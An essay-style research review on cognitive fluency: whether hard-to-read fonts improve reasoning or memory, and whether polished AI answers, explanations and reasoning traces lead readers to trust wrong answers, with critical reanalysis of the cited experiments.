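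The early replications gave some support to the idea that strain makes people think harder. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013) found no overall benefit from hard-to-read print, but in their last two experiments it raised scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test among people of high cognitive ability.

Meyer and colleagues then tested the idea with much more data. Four samples of Yale students averaged 2.16 with clear print and 2.09 with hard-to-read print. More than 5,000 people also did six puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. Hard-to-read print didn't help them, however well they did on the puzzles.

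In the most direct test, after people had answered the three problems, the researchers told them that 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days were wrong and let them try again. 2,145 people then solved all three, so they had the ability. Before the hints, those people had averaged 2.46 correct answers with clear print and 2.45 with hard-to-read print. They had missed about half a problem each on average, so strain could have raised their scores, but it did not.

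If strain helped only able people, it would widen the gap between high and low scores. But the spread of scores was almost identical for the two kinds of print, so ability doesn't explain why the original result failed to replicate.

### Signs of extra thought

Strain might still make people think more without improving their answers. In the four studies of the Cognitive Reflection Test that recorded time, people took about 53 seconds with hard-to-read print and 50 with clear print. Only those who scored highest on the intelligence test took longer with the hard-to-read print. That fits the claim that strain affects able people most, but they didn't get more answers right, and Meyer and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the result.

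Some of the delay may come from reading, but Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, reported that a delay remained after they allowed for reading time. They also asked some people for a quick first answer before letting them reconsider. Hard-to-read print did not affect how long people took to give the first answer. In one experiment it made them reconsider for longer, but they did not change their answers more often.

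Thompson and colleagues suggest that hard-to-read print causes a vague unease, and that most people respond by looking for reasons to keep the answer they already have. This would explain why they take longer but do no better. But justifying an answer should still take effort, and people's pupils usually widen during mental effort. Juan Guevara Pinto found no such widening when he varied the print of the Cognitive Reflection Test. His study was an undergraduate thesis, so this is limited evidence that people made no extra effort.

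Confidence is a better guide to whether people mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem. The 2007 paper reported some evidence that they do, but it came from people who were doing a different task or who judged the problems without solving them. Thompson and colleagues found that hard-to-read print did not lower people's confidence when they were solving the problems themselves. People notice that the print is hard to read, but there is little evidence that they conclude the problem is hard, so Kahneman's explanation seems to fail before System 2 becomes involved.

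### Ease of reading and ease of answering

A different kind of ease does seem to affect how much people think. Thompson and colleagues distinguish perceptual fluency, here how easily a problem can be read, from answer fluency, how easily an answer comes to mind. They measured answer fluency by how quickly people gave a first answer to logic and probability problems. People then rated how right that answer felt.

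First answers felt more right when they came faster. The more right an answer felt, the less time people spent reconsidering it and the less often they changed it. Ease of reading had no effect on how right an answer felt, and the speed of an answer had the same effect whether the print was easy or hard to read.

Alter and colleagues objected that ease of reading helps an answer come easily. If so, clear print should have produced faster first answers, but Thompson and colleagues found that it did not. An answer may come quickly because it is familiar or believable, and printing the problem clearly does not make the answer more familiar or believable.

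The evidence on answer fluency also has a weakness, because the researchers measured the speed of first answers but did not control it. A person who knows a subject well may answer quickly, feel sure and have little reason to reconsider, without using speed as a cue. Still, people tend to think more when their first answer comes slowly, which is closer to Kahneman's claim than any result from the font experiments.

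This kind of strain does little to prevent tempting mistakes. In the bat-and-ball problem, the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind at once, so the person feels no difficulty when checking would help.

### Hard-to-read fonts and learning

Hard-to-read fonts might help people remember a text even if they don't help them reason about it. Connor Diemand-Yauman, Daniel Oppenheimer and Erikka Vaughan reported in 2011 that students learned more from material in these fonts. The proposed explanation was again that difficulty leads to deeper thinking. It drew on the idea of desirable difficulties, which are conditions that make studying harder but improve long-term memory.

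By 2015, the evidence that hard-to-read text improves memory looked more promising than the evidence that it improves reasoning. Meyer and colleagues cited six papers that found a memory benefit and two that did not, and suggested that slower reading might help people remember. But in 2018, Xie and colleagues pooled 39 experiments with 3,135 participants and found an average effect on learning of almost zero (*d* = 0.01).

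Some learners could benefit from strain even if the average effect is zero. Lehmann and colleagues reported in 2016 that hard-to-read text helped people who can hold more information in mind at once, but their study had only 47 participants. A preregistered replication with 96 participants found no such pattern.

Sans Forgetica, a font designed to create a desirable difficulty, has gaps in its letters that readers must fill in. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues found in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* that it did not improve memory. *Cognitive Reflection Test Performance with Arial and Sans Forgetica Font* reports moderate evidence that it doesn't improve reasoning either. People who had just solved the test problems in Sans Forgetica rated Arial as harder to read than people who had used Arial throughout did, so the contrast between the two fonts may shrink with use.

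## Fluent but wrong AI outputs and arguments

Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that treating ease as a sign of truth is reasonable as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that is right more often than chance.

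Their argument concerns statements that feel easy to process because a person has encountered them before. They assume that a repeated falsehood feels just as easy as a repeated truth, so an easy statement is as likely to be true as the average statement the person has encountered. If 90% of those are true, someone who believes every easy statement will be right 90% of the time. People are more hesitant, and students in a 2009 experiment judged only about 59% of repeated statements true. But even someone who accepts a random 60% of easy statements and rejects the rest will be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which is still better than chance.

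Reber and Unkelbach chose the 90% figure as an illustration. They defend it by noting that speakers usually say what they believe, and that a study of cancer information on Wikipedia and a professional website found errors in fewer than 2% of cases. On their assumption, though, ease doesn't help a person separate the truths they have met from the falsehoods, so all of the accuracy comes from the reliability of the person's sources.

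Ease may be a better sign of truth than the calculation suggests. The Great Pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people should come across the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and ideas that fit together are easier to process.

In five experiments with 712 people, *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) tested whether true statements feel easier than false ones. Participants rated true sums as easier to read than false ones. But when they didn't know whether a statement was true, true statements felt no easier than false ones. The feeling of ease followed what people believed, so it didn't help them judge statements when they didn't know the answer.

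### Cue validity as a likelihood ratio

Cue validity is how well a sign, such as ease of reading, separates true statements from false ones in a given environment. A likelihood ratio expresses it as a number, by comparing how often true statements read well with how often false ones do:

odds of truth after reading = odds before × P(reads well if true) / P(reads well if false)

The numbers in this table are invented. In both rows, the reader starts with even odds that the statement is true.

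| Environment | Reads well if true | Reads well if false | Ratio | Chance of truth if it reads well | Chance of truth if it reads badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prose takes effort | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| Good prose costs nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

In the first environment, fluent prose raises the odds that a statement is true from even to 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. Clumsy prose is informative there too, because 20% of true statements read badly compared with 60% of false ones. In the second environment, the reader learns nothing about a statement's truth from either kind of prose.

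A text can still be reliable when the ratio is 1. If an AI system gets 90% of questions on some subject right, a polished answer from it has a 90% chance of being right. An answer from a more accurate system is more likely to be right, but that system's remaining mistakes may still read as well as its correct answers.

### Why language models weaken the cue

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain the change by the effort writing takes. Articulate writing used to require education and editing, so it was some evidence that the writer was competent. A language model can write polished prose about almost anything with almost no human effort, whether or not the content is right.

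The way language models write helps explain why their errors can read as smoothly as their correct answers. A model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the words so far. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this procedure produces both true and false sentences. They go much further and argue that models don't form beliefs about the world at all, but a model that knew a great deal could still make fluent mistakes.

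The ratio could even fall below 1. A model asked to simplify a text may drop the qualifications that made it accurate, which would make the more readable version more likely to be wrong. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI summaries of scientific papers can read clearly while overstating what the papers found.

These arguments make a ratio near 1 plausible, but none of the papers measures how often right and wrong AI answers read well. The experiments on readers instead test how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones when they have little but the text to go on.

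### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with answers and explanations from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o). Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, though most lacked the knowledge to check.

The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little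 of it to readers.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than no explanation. The data were 25 times more likely if the difference between long and short was real than if it wasn't. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. People also trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure".

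### Fluent fabrications

Zhang and colleagues gave 81 people short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others were fabricated in the same scholarly style, with details such as a fictional Hua Dynasty. People who saw the plain text rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

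Zhang and colleagues call this a fluency trap, in which readers take good writing as a sign of truth. One participant said they had judged by "how the text was worded and flowed". But the experiment can't show that fluency was responsible, because it had no clumsy versions of the summaries for comparison. The ratings may have been similar only because people knew too little about the subjects to judge.

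The topics also differed in the plain-text condition, where the true summary was always about quantum computing and the fabrications were always about silk or matcha. Each person saw only one plain text, so the comparison is between different people reading about different subjects. If quantum computing sounds less believable than the history of silk, the difference in topic could have hidden a real ability to spot fabrications.

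*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also describes a fluency trap. Its 154 participants found news written by AI about as legitimate as news written by people, but the researchers did not measure the fluency of either. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The rating forms changed along with the tasks, so density may not be the reason.

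### Arguments for right and wrong answers

An argument can also be easy to follow and wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

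Five groups of 25 people saw the answers. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long working-out it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read an explanation of why the answer was right, which a model wrote on instruction even when the answer was wrong. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

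Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones. How often people accepted wrong answers can still be calculated. Those who read a one-sided explanation accepted 66.0% of all answers, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, so about 29% of all answers were both accepted and wrong. Since half of all answers were wrong, these people accepted about 58% of the wrong ones.

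| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations fit the conclusion better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

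Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than roughly 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The 4-point rise is therefore weak evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers. Traces appeared to help by widening the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by 15 points, but that figure is also uncertain because it combines the error in four separate rates. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results.

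If traces do help, it may be because they are more valid cues to whether an answer is right than one-sided explanations are. The model wrote each trace while trying to solve the problem, so a wrong answer may come with visible confusion or a step that doesn't follow. It wrote the one-sided explanations to defend an answer it had been given, so a convincing explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

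When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they said that it hadn't, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged correctly 67% of the time. This is the closest result to Kahneman's account, since a feeling of understanding went with belief but not with accuracy. But it is a correlation, and people who already believed an answer may have been more willing to call the reasoning helpful.

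### Whether ease is responsible

The main objection to treating these findings as evidence about cognitive ease is that length, a confident tone and giving reasons are different from ease of processing. A 115-word explanation takes more work to read than a nine-word answer, so if confidence depended on ease alone, readers would trust the explanation less, not more. People may trust longer explanations because they think someone who can give reasons is more likely to be right. "I am sure" is also a direct claim about how reliable the answer is, which a reader can believe without any feeling of ease.

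Length might still have its effect partly through repetition, which is the best-supported link between ease and judged truth. Steyvers and colleagues print an example in which the ordinary explanation gives the answer at the start and again at the end, but they did not test whether the repetition mattered.

It isn't clear whether AI text is easier to read than human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and judged the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. But *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found the AI-written articles more complex and harder to read than the human ones, according to a readability formula.

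Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had a model rewrite 496 human-written articles while keeping their content. They then trained a second model on records of people's eye movements to estimate reading times. The rewrites were shorter and used longer and rarer words, although each word was more predictable from its context. The second model predicted that the rewrites would take slightly less time to read overall but more time per word, so polished text can be easier to read in one way and harder in another.

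A direct test would take the same AI answers, right and wrong, and vary only how easy they are to read. A brief search found no such experiment, although one may exist. In the closest study, by Mao and colleagues, 306 people rated what they believed was a passage translated into Chinese and back into English, with the original shown beside it. One version of the translation was easier to read, and the other kept more of the original content.

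For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher than the easier one on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.57). For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the two versions scored almost the same (*g* = 0.01), even though the easier one had lost much more of the content. Perhaps people could see what was missing from a simple story but not from difficult philosophy, or ease may have made up for the lost content in the harder passages.

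The study can't distinguish between these explanations because readability and content changed together. Mao and colleagues also tested the two versions in different periods and asked about the quality of a translation, not whether a claim was true.

### Remedies

Experiments on other kinds of text found that hard-to-read fonts don't make people reason better, which rules out one obvious remedy. Unkelbach's training experiments suggest that people can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, but this wouldn't help them tell right AI answers from wrong ones if both read equally well. Readers would do better to ignore the polish and look for features that are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Judging whether a claim is true when first reading it may also help, since this greatly reduces the later effect of repetition on the judged truth of trivia statements.

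A "Made with AI" label gives the reader no information about any particular claim in a text. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that such labels made people doubt headlines even when these were true or written by humans. Zhang and colleagues describe the same penalty, but their experiment doesn't show it. With a label, fabrications averaged 5.04 and true texts averaged 6.70, which was higher than true texts scored without one. The topics differed again, so this isn't good evidence for labels either.

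Another approach is to make the wording of an answer match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence agreed, such as when an answer to which the model gave a low probability was worded with "I am not sure." People's confidence then tracked the accuracy of the answers more closely, but they did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

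In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, 46.9% of the time compared with 54.2% when they saw the answer alone. That difference could be due to chance, and people who saw a reasoning trace judged just as accurately overall. Both the two-sided arguments and the summaries led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided arguments, which had larger effects. Two-sided arguments look most useful where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

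Part of their appeal is that a case against an answer can point to a real mistake only if the answer is wrong. In Palod and colleagues' example, the AI has solved an integral correctly, and the objections mostly list mistakes that someone might have made. A reader who notices that none of them applies has some reason to think the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues instead placed a panel next to the text showing how many of its claims had been verified and by which sources. With this panel, fabrications averaged 3.93 and true texts 8.08, a gap of 4.15 points. But the researchers set the panel by hand so that it was always right, which amounted to telling readers which texts to believe.

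The automatic score that would replace those perfect signals is far weaker. It combines a count of supporting web sources with a check for contradictions among the model's answers to the same question, asked five times. On 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged wrong, the score separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.535 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64), barely above chance.

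Counting sources was no better than guessing (0.470), partly because popular misconceptions have plenty of support online. The consistency check did somewhat better by itself (0.601), but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

The same cue-validity calculation applies to the panel as to the prose. If the panel never marks a false text as verified, a "verified" mark is conclusive. If the mark appears about as often on false texts as on true ones, the ratio is near 1 again, and readers have a new reason to trust a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test how people respond when the panel is wrong, and they name false "verified" signals as a case to study next.
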